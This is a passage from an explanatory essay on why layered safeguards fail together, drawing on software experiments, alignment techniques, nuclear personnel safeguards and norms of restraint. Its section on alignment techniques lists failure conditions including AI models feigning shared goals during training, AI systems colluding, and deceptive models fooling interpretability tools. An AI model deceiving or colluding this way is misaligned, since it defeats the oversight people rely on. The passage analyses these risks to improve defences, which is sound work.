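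Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as the roughly 127 that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, which suggests that they didn't arise simply because students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several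 of the same mistakes as others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone. The students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. A small example shows how this could make programs fail together even if nobody copied anyone. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, and that every program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard case but never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all cases, and two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard cases, or 0.25% of the total. That is a hundred times the 0.0025% we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

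They also suggest that testing may catch one person's unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. If so, careful testing could improve each program but leave a larger fraction of its remaining faults shared with the others, as in the example where β doubled.

Supporters of N-version programming, most of them associated with Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, blamed the result on undisciplined methods and classroom programmers. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which reached the same conclusion with programmers who used a method closely related to the critics' own.

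Redundancy still helped in the experiment, though much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. According to Knight and Leveson, the average program failed on 0.07% of cases, while the average group of three, deciding by vote, failed on 0.004%. If the failures had been independent, the group figure would have been about 0.0001%. The programs were short, at no more than about a thousand lines, and the researchers left open whether the result would extend to other software.

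More experiments might not show whether safeguards fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. Safeguards against catastrophe have the same problem, because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to measure how often the safeguards fail together.

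AI programmers seem to have similar blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that errors become more correlated across many pairs of models as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company that has one model write its software and another look for weaknesses may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

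### Alignment techniques and their common weaknesses

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai look for the same problem in AI alignment techniques, which aim to keep AI systems from causing harm. They first compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together 10% of the time, so the single technique is better. On the beta-factor model, the ten would be no better than the one even if β were just 0.1.

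They then compare seven techniques against seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- a model becomes broadly harmful after narrow training, for example on writing insecure code;
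- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

Three techniques share almost all of these weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the higher-rated ones. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model as the rater, guided by written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Of the seven failure conditions, cost threatens none of the three techniques because all are affordable. Five conditions threaten all three, and collusion threatens the two that rely on AI supervisors or feedback. A developer who used all three would still have no protection designed for those five conditions. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a common training process and to the shared assumption that evaluating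 work is easier than producing it.

They see more promise in combining two less similar techniques. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering looks for concepts such as honesty inside a model and alters them. Collusion does not affect it, but a deceptive model might trick it. In the table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that definitely defeats both. It is still not known whether debate works in practice or is compatible with current training methods.

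Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They cover only a sample of techniques and failure modes, and they base their judgements on theory and existing studies rather than on new tests of joint failure. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. In the table, they mark iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Because the table's entries are yes or no, they cannot give a value for β. The table is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how safe any of them would be.

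### Dividing a budget

Anyone with several layers of defence also has to decide which to strengthen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance that a given risk causes human extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The formula does not require the layers to fail independently, because g and e are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have already failed. If one cause weakens all three layers, g or e will be higher.

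Because the three chances multiply, halving any of them halves the total. Lowering a chance by ten percentage points halves the total if that chance starts at 20%, but cuts the total by only a ninth if it starts at 90%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which chance can be halved the most times for a given amount of money.

Splitting a large budget across layers usually reduces risk more than spending it all on one, because the cheapest improvements to any layer run out. Suppose that the first halving of each layer's chance of failure costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. Spending $7 billion on prevention alone would buy three halvings and cut the risk to 1/8 of its original level. Splitting the same money across prevention, response and resilience would buy one halving for each layer and a second for two of them, which would cut the risk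 to 1/32.

Splitting a budget makes less sense when it is small. If a first halving of g or e cost $4 billion instead, someone with $3 billion should spend it all on prevention, where it would buy two halvings. Splitting is also wasteful when one layer can hardly be improved. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid, which would be so destructive from the start that g is close to 1. Money would do more good spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

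The rule also leaves out interactions between layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of disease but also delay research on a treatment. A problem in one place can also weaken a safeguard elsewhere. Before the deadliest accident in aviation history, a terrorist attack at one airport diverted flights to another. The second airport became so congested that staff could not keep taxiing aircraft off the take-off route, and two aircraft collided on the runway. Shared budgets and working habits can create similar links between human safeguards.

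### When an adversary chooses the path

All these formulas treat the chance of failure as fixed. That may be reasonable for a corroding valve, but an attacker looks for the weakest part of a power station. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly point out that an actor who wants to kill everyone could anticipate other people's plans for survival and respond to them.

A thief might have two ways to steal a dangerous pathogen. Four independent layers, each of which fails 10% of the time, guard the first, so an attempt succeeds 0.01% of the time. A single layer with the same failure rate guards the second. A thief who chose at random would succeed about 5% of the time. A thief who knew the defences would choose the second and succeed 10% of the time, and adding a fifth layer to the first would make no difference.

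Repeated attempts also favor the attacker. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over a hundred independent attempts, and more if the attacker learns from each failure. An attacker can also raise β by searching for the shared weakness or bribing an insider who has access to several layers, so β is not a fixed background rate. Average performance can therefore be a poor guide. A filter that stops 99% of a standard set of attacks may stop none of those that someone designs after studying it.

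## People: selection, judgement and insiders

An insider may be able to defeat several layers at once, so a society that relies on layers also relies on the people who operate them. Those people control who gets access, notice what rules and machines miss, refuse or stop dangerous actions, and report wrongdoing.

### What each job needs

To control access, an official needs information about candidates beyond what they choose to reveal, and the power to turn them down even when a post is hard to fill. The official also has to repeat the check, because someone who was reliable when hired may later fall ill, get into debt or become bitter.

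To notice a problem, people need to know how the system normally behaves and how it tends to go wrong. A second source of evidence and attention both help a great deal, but attention is hard to keep up when the last few hundred checks have found nothing.

A person who may have to refuse an order or stop a task needs clear authority to do so, enough time to use it, and superiors who will not punish an honest mistake. Someone who reports wrongdoing needs a recipient who is not involved in it, protection from retaliation, and some reason to think the recipient will act. Some employees of AI companies have asked for similar conditions for reporting in open letters.

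### Stanislav Petrov and the 1983 false alarm

The best-known case of human judgement in nuclear history took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the political tension at the time, when the United States was openly planning to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe in response to Soviet ones.

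The warning system's computers classified signals from a satellite as missile launches. Petrov doubted the warning because he had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and the system showed only a handful. Radar had not confirmed the launches either. He telephoned his commanders and reported a false alarm, although he could not be sure it was one.

Petrov's usual job probably helped. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, and an officer who knew it only from its manual might have trusted it more.

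The popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war may overstate his role. It assumes the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles as soon as its sensors detected an attack, but Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. A warning could have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to retaliate. Even then, the forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

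The alarm also went up the chain of command automatically, whatever Petrov thought of it. At least three more command centres would have assessed it: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. One of them would very probably have recognised it as false. Petrov does not seem to have claimed that he saved the world.

Petrov's judgement still had value. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. They would have been looking at the same satellite data with his confirmation attached, so their assessments would not have been fully independent of his. Even a preliminary command would have been dangerous during a tense autumn. Petrov was one layer among several, and he acted well without knowing how reliable the others were.

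It is also hard to draw a general rule about human judgement from a single good decision. An officer who dismissed every warning of a nuclear missile attack without looking at the evidence would have been right every time so far. Petrov's case is instructive because he had reasons for his doubt and a telephone line to people who could act on it.

### What happened on submarine B-59

The evidence for a second famous case is much weaker. On the night of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced near American ships to charge its exhausted batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, later described aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres overhead, powerful searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells. The National Security Archive (2022) published his account in English for the first time.

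Ryurik Ketov, another submarine commander, said in a 2012 interview that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, who could see that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

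Ketov was not aboard, however, and the three members of B-59's crew who gave similar accounts did not see the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov saw it, but his only known public statement mentions neither an order to use the torpedo nor his own part in stopping it. He said only that within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. One crew member's claim that Savitsky ordered the torpedo's assembly is still controversial. The National Security Archive treats the near-use of the weapon as real, and the accounts broadly agree, but the popular image of Arkhipov casting a lone vote against a launch goes well beyond them.

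### The two-person rule

Neither Petrov's expertise nor Arkhipov's presence on the tower was part of a plan to prevent a mistaken launch. The two-person rule is meant to provide a second observer by design. Under U.S. Air Force (2020) rules, nobody may be alone in a "no-lone zone", an area where a single person could tamper with a nuclear weapon or one of its critical components. Each member of the team must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot an incorrect act promptly, so a guard who does not understand the task cannot serve as the second person.

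Team members must also take immediate steps to stop an unauthorised act, report deviations to a supervisor, and follow the rule until other authorised people relieve them or the weapon is secure. An opportunity to tamper counts as a violation even if nobody touches anything. A team member may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. Emergencies can also justify an exception, but exercises cannot.

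The U.S. Air Force now claims less for the rule than it once did. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave the rule's purpose as ensuring that a lone person could not carry out an incorrect or unauthorised act. Under the 2020 rules, the purpose is to "minimize and detect" opportunities for such an act.

This is sensible, because two people aren't necessarily two independent layers. They may be friends, share a misunderstanding or agree to steal something together. A junior member may also hesitate to challenge a senior one. The rule works best against a single disloyal person and against slips that a competent colleague would notice, and worst when both people are wrong for the same reason.

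### The personnel reliability programme

Every member of a two-person team must first pass through a personnel reliability programme. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) lays down the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials identify the posts that need certification and keep their number to a minimum. "Critical" posts generally combine access to weapons with technical knowledge, as with missile crews. "Controlled" posts involve access without that knowledge, as with crane operators. Cooks and clerks without access need no certification.
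2. A certifying official verifies the candidate's security clearance. Critical posts normally require a Top Secret investigation and controlled posts a Secret one, and investigators repeat the process every five years.
3. Medical staff go through the candidate's health records. If the records are inadequate, they carry out their own evaluation, with a mental health consultation where there are signs that it is needed.
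4. The certifying official reads the personnel file, interviews the candidate in person and decides whether to certify. Staff in the programme also have to take drug tests.
5. Supervisors and colleagues keep watching after certification. Members agree to let officials review medical, police and credit records, and they must report anything about themselves or others that might affect reliability.
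6. If a doubt arises, the certifying official can suspend a member for up to three months, and extend this to a year, without starting to revoke the certification. Decertification requires written reasons within 15 working days and a review by a second official.

A candidate can begin work with interim certification before their background investigation is finished, but two people with interim certification may not form a team. Otherwise, the two-person rule could depend on two people whose background checks are incomplete.

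The fifth step is the hardest to rely on because people must volunteer information that could lead to them or a friend losing a job. Suspension helps because members can step aside during an illness or a divorce without permanent loss, but only if they believe it will work that way. The procedure also tests dependability far more than the ability to stay attentive during dull work.

### Minot to Barksdale, 2007

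A lapse of attention allowed a B-52 bomber to fly six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana on 30 August 2007 without anyone knowing that the warheads were aboard. The flight was part of a programme to move missiles after crews had removed their warheads. Each wing was to carry six missiles on a mounting called a pylon.

Staff at Minot had changed the movement plan to replace one of the two pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They had not updated the documents that crews used for daily work, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its warheads.

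Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage facility had to verify every weapon inside before doing anything else. The convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew then each had to check the missiles again. None did so properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* adds that an officer in the aircrew inspected only one pylon, the harmless one. At Barksdale the aircraft stood on the ramp for nine hours before a convoy crew came to unload it, followed the procedure and found the warheads.

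The four checks were not independent. If they had been, they would very rarely have all failed on the same flight. The crews all believed the missiles were inert, so they all had the same reason to skip the check. They also shared bad habits. The first verification should take about 45 minutes, but the Defense Science Board found that convoy crews had begun connecting the trailer before it was finished. A single sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon had replaced the placards and orange cones that once marked inert missiles. Some crews did not think "verify" meant a physical check.

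Commanders had also dropped the requirement for each crew to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons as they changed hands. They kept this requirement for the warheads of intercontinental missiles, which regularly leave the base. These shortcuts saved time and caused no visible harm for years, so they are good examples of Reason's latent conditions.

Inspectors did not notice the drift. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the investigation, told senators that the scope of nuclear inspections had become "too thin" (*Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Inspections sometimes required a base to prepare only one aircraft. The Defense Science Board also blamed a long decline in attention to nuclear work after the Cold War. The Pentagon had received credible warnings about this decline for at least a decade.

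The crew at Barksdale caught the error with the same kind of check that had failed four times at Minot. People can therefore be a strong safeguard even late in a chain of errors, but only if they check as though nobody had checked before.

### The missile officers' cheating scandal

In 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to monthly proficiency tests. Investigators found out by accident while looking into alleged drug use involving three missile officers at the base, when they came across test material on the officers' phones. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said in the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that four officers were at the centre of the ring, and that the phones showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

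The investigation eventually implicated 100 officers. A review of 88 cases substantiated 79 and cleared nine officers. *Malmstrom Commander Resigns*, from Breaking Defense, breaks down the 79:

| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Both sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
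| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so the substantiated cases involved about two in five of them. All of them worked under a programme that required them to report one another's unreliable behaviour. When the scandal broke, the Air Force had identified 34 officers, and none of them had told their leaders, according to a statement by its chief of staff, published by Air Force Global Strike Command.

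If each of the 34 had independently had just a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about 3%. Many had taken part and so had a reason to keep quiet, which shows how quickly a shared practice can remove a reporting system's redundancy.

The officers could have passed without cheating. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated 100% as the real standard and sometimes based promotions on scores alone. Wilson blamed an "unhealthy" emphasis on perfection and a fear of failure that kept people from admitting weaknesses. Investigators also found that leaders had demanded high scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending, according to the Observer-Reporter. The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership positions, and the wing commander resigned.

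Wilson said that the cheating never endangered the weapons and that investigators had found no evidence of it at other bases. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because investigators spoke to focus groups at those bases and asked crew members to disclose anything that might disqualify them. The same kind of self-reporting had just failed at Malmstrom.

### The anthrax letters

Nobody at Minot or Malmstrom was trying to cause a catastrophe. The leading case of a suspected insider who meant harm is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17 others. American authorities closed the investigation in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*). Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious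 disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the case.

As part of that case, the FBI traced the spores genetically to RMR-1029, a flask of anthrax in Ivins's care. It also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory, which the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* show in a chart.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from the flask but did not prove that they did. If they did, someone would have had to grow more spores after taking material from it. The review weakens an important part of the case against Ivins, but the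 committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence or offer a view on his guilt.

If the FBI was right, the Army's screening failed badly. Also in 2011, a panel of behavioural experts who studied Ivins's psychiatric records found a long history of disturbance. Had the Army known of it when he joined the institute in 1980, that history would have disqualified him from a security clearance. Officials could have obtained the medical records that contained this information. However, the panel started from the FBI's conclusion, and warning signs are much easier to recognise when the person is already thought to be a murderer.

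Suppose that one of 10,000 laboratory workers is planning an attack, and that a screening test flags 90% of attackers and 5% of everyone else. The test would probably flag the attacker, but it would also flag about 500 innocent people. Removing everyone flagged would be unjust and would discourage their colleagues from seeing doctors. It is better to respond to a flag by investigating further, or by making sure that the person does not work alone, than by presuming guilt.

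### What other insider cases have in common

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two American scholars of nuclear security, looked for patterns across such cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They observe that insiders committed or helped with every theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose circumstances are known. In 1992, a worker at a Russian plant in Podolsk stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to fall within the losses the plant's accountants expected.

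Their advice is mostly a list of assumptions to avoid. Managers tend to think that the problem exists only in other organisations, that background checks will solve it, and that somebody will act on warning signs. They also plan for a lone insider, but a two-person rule would not have stopped the two bodyguards who together killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984.

Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security failed, so their work cannot show how often background checks or two-person rules succeed. An employer who turns away a future thief will usually never know it. The cases are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of which safeguards are worth having, but they support the lesson from Minot that written rules are a poor guide to what people do.

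### Can organisations keep this up?

Good selection and clear duties help only if an organisation maintains them for decades. Two schools of research disagree about whether it can.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems with both "interactive complexity", where small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and "tight coupling", where the effects spread too fast for people to intervene. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. Operators also face a dilemma, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

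Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to defy such predictions, spending long periods observing aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They describe these "high reliability organisations" as having leaders who put safety first, people who back one another up, constant training, and close attention to small errors. Authority also moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor has a duty to halt flight operations if they see a danger. If the researchers are right, organisations that keep to these practices can run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents.

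In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and judged normal accident theory the better guide. He chose this history as a hard test for Perrow, because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but he found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan also found that secrecy, rivalry between services and fear of blame kept organisations from learning from such events.

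The Berkeley researchers replied that they had tried to explain how some organisations did so well, and had never claimed that any organisation was free of accidents or that these organisations' practices guaranteed safety. The two schools therefore disagree less about what good practice is than about how long it lasts and how much danger remains.

Each side's evidence has an obvious bias. The Berkeley group picked organisations with good records, which might be partly due to luck. Perrow and Sagan looked for accidents and near misses, which a large enough search will find. A decade without a disaster fits both theories, since Perrow expects disasters to be rare. A near miss can also count as proof either that the system nearly failed or that its last safeguard worked.

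Comparisons between similar organisations would be more informative. Perrow's theory implies that complex, tightly coupled systems should have more serious accidents than simpler ones, even when both are well run. The Berkeley work implies that accident rates should differ greatly between plants that use the same technology but have different practices. Researchers would need to count severe events per year of operation rather than reported near misses, because a plant where staff report mistakes honestly will look worse than one where they hide them. Nuclear war can't be studied this way because there are no events to count.

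Minot and Malmstrom fit neither theory perfectly. Nothing at Minot was too complex to understand, and a crew that looked carefully at the missiles would have found the warheads, as one eventually did. That supports the Berkeley view of what good practice can achieve. But the practice decayed over more than a decade, under commanders who knew what the weapons were, which supports Sagan's doubts about whether good practice lasts. At Malmstrom, leaders' heavy emphasis on perfection led people to hide their weaknesses.

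### Keeping nuclear decisions in human hands

Several governments have promised that people, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping humans in control of that decision and of every action critical to informing it and carrying it out. On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed at a meeting in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual American defence law. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

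The Lima statement matters because it was the first of its kind between the two countries, and because neither had to give up any capability to agree to it. The lack of any such concession also makes it a weak safeguard. The two leaders did not define human control or set up any way to verify it, and an inspector could hardly tell from outside how much a commander relies on software. The statement covers only the decision, while the 2022 commitment also covers the information behind it.

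That information may matter more than who gives the order. The 2023 essay *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* explains that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment of a situation is correct. Petrov could doubt his computer because he understood its software, knew what a real attack should look like and could see that radar had not confirmed one. A president who had a few minutes to decide, and one confident assessment that nobody in the room could explain, would formally be in control but would have very little chance to use that control.

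## Norms: how restraint spreads, holds and breaks

The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima has no inspectors or penalties to enforce it. If it restrains leaders, it will do so as a norm, which they keep out of shame, habit or fear that the other side would copy a breach. Such norms have sometimes restrained governments and scientists in the past.

### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages that norms between states tend to pass through. The first is emergence, when campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention on the treatment of wounded soldiers and medical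 staff.

The second stage is the cascade. Once enough states have adopted a norm, others follow quickly, even without much pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on land mines spread much faster, from about 60 states by May 1997 to the 124 that backed the Ottawa treaty that December.

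In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Professional training helps, because it teaches people what to value as well as what to do. Many norms never reach this stage. The international temperance campaign failed, although many of its organisers had also worked against slavery or for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms are thought to do better if they are clear and specific or if they protect innocent people from bodily harm, although some scholars doubt that a norm's content decides its success.

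The one-third threshold is a tentative generalisation and can mislead when the danger is a catastrophe. The mine ban could save many lives even though the United States refused to join, but a ban on building a self-spreading pathogen could fail completely if one capable laboratory ignored it. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this by describing some states as "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and for a few technologies everyone able to build them is critical.

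### Reputation, identity and reciprocity

A government may follow a norm to protect its reputation. Other states trust a "rogue state" less, and Finnemore and Sikkink add that citizens judge their own government partly by what foreigners think of it. Identity is a second reason. Leaders want to belong to a group, such as liberal democracies, and to think well of themselves, so they do what its members do.

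A third reason is reciprocity, which does not depend on moral feeling. Each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same, and because striking first would end the other's restraint.

The motives for keeping a norm fail in different circumstances. Concern for reputation does little to prevent a breach that nobody will discover. Identity does not restrain someone who does not want to belong to the group. Reciprocity fails when the other side has already stopped cooperating. Russia never joined the mine ban and laid mines widely in Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. All five had accepted the norm for years but came to think keeping it would weaken their defences.

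### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, though many American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use as soon as people could get them.

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes much of the non-use of nuclear weapons to a "nuclear taboo", a de facto prohibition on using them first. She defines the taboo as the belief that first use is wrong rather than the record of non-use, so the record alone cannot prove that the taboo exists. She looks for evidence in how people talk about the weapons, in agreements that limit them and in changes to military policy. She prefers "taboo" to "norm" because people see any use as crossing a bright line into a world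 of unimaginable consequences. Leaders began using the word in the early 1950s.

She concedes that the taboo is odd, since nuclear powers openly own the weapons and prepare to use them. The law was also unsettled when she wrote. The World Court had found in 1996 that using nuclear weapons was generally unlawful, but could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty banning the weapons came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

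Tannenwald's best argument is that the American government resisted the nuclear taboo for years, because it wanted to be free to rely on nuclear weapons. The pressure for the taboo came from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb. That is evidence against the view of realists, who explain international politics by power and interest and would expect such a norm to serve the strongest states.

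The political scientist T. V. Paul makes the weaker claim that the non-use of nuclear weapons is a "tradition" rather than a taboo. He argues that a real taboo would stop people from even discussing a breach, whereas nuclear states have written plans for using the weapons and have considered doing so in several crises. According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, he thinks the weapons' effects are so horrifying that any user would badly damage its reputation, and this leads governments to deter themselves.

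A simpler explanation is deterrence: states hold back because they fear retaliation. This explains well why the superpowers held back once each could destroy the other. It explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or Britain against Argentina in 1982, since neither enemy had any. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) therefore calls deterrence "either wrong or incomplete" as an explanation. Defenders of deterrence can reply that some of these enemies had support from nuclear-armed states, and that nuclear weapons would have been of little military use in most of these wars.

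There is only one history of nuclear non-use to judge from, and Tannenwald accepts that luck played some part in it. Paul's version seems to fit the record best, because leaders did consider using nuclear weapons and still decided against it, even where retaliation was unlikely. The explanations also have different implications for small, precise nuclear weapons. If restraint depends on horror at the effects, as Paul argues, a weapon that killed far fewer civilians might weaken it. The size of the weapon should matter much less if people object to any nuclear use at all.

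### What Americans tell pollsters

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested the nuclear taboo with a survey experiment. Americans read about a possible strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria and chose between nuclear and conventional weapons. The researchers varied each option's chance of success. According to *Where is the nuclear taboo* (2011), a blog post written before the study was published, a small majority favoured the nuclear strike when it had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one had 70%. Support rose further as the gap widened. Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons worried about setting a dangerous precedent and had no moral objection. This concern about reciprocity suggests a tradition more than a taboo.

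Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked about a much bloodier choice, modelled on the one that President Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario, the United States is at war with Iran and can either continue a ground invasion, at the cost of about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Different groups of respondents read different versions:

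- When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, just over 59% said that they would support a president who ordered the strike.
- When it would kill two million, the figure was still about 59%, as The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reported. Fewer people, almost half, preferred the strike themselves, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.
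- When the United States could instead end the war by letting Ayatollah Khamenei remain as a spiritual leader, more than 40% still chose to kill 100,000 people, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

Concern for American soldiers does not easily explain the third result, which *War on the Rocks* interprets as a sign of a desire for revenge.

Later experiments have mostly found similar support. In surveys in the United States and India described by Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out. Support was no lower when the attacker was an ally or partner than when it was the respondent's own government. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so these surveys are weak evidence of attitudes when retaliation is likely. Researchers who have varied the Iran scenario since 2019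 have found that answers depend a good deal on the context and the person.

One reply is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Where is the nuclear taboo* points out that hardly anyone in Washington had seriously proposed using them in a preventive war against Iran, whatever voters might accept. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the public differs from national security elites because most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. Survey respondents also answer in a few minutes and don't have to persuade advisers, allies or generals.

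This reply defends only a narrower version of the taboo. Tannenwald's evidence includes public opinion, and she argues that pressure from ordinary people helped create the taboo. If it now survives mainly among officials, a president who did not share it would face less resistance from voters than her theory implies. The surveys are good evidence against relying on public revulsion to prevent a president from using the bomb, though they do not show that a president would use it.

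### Three tests of scientific restraint

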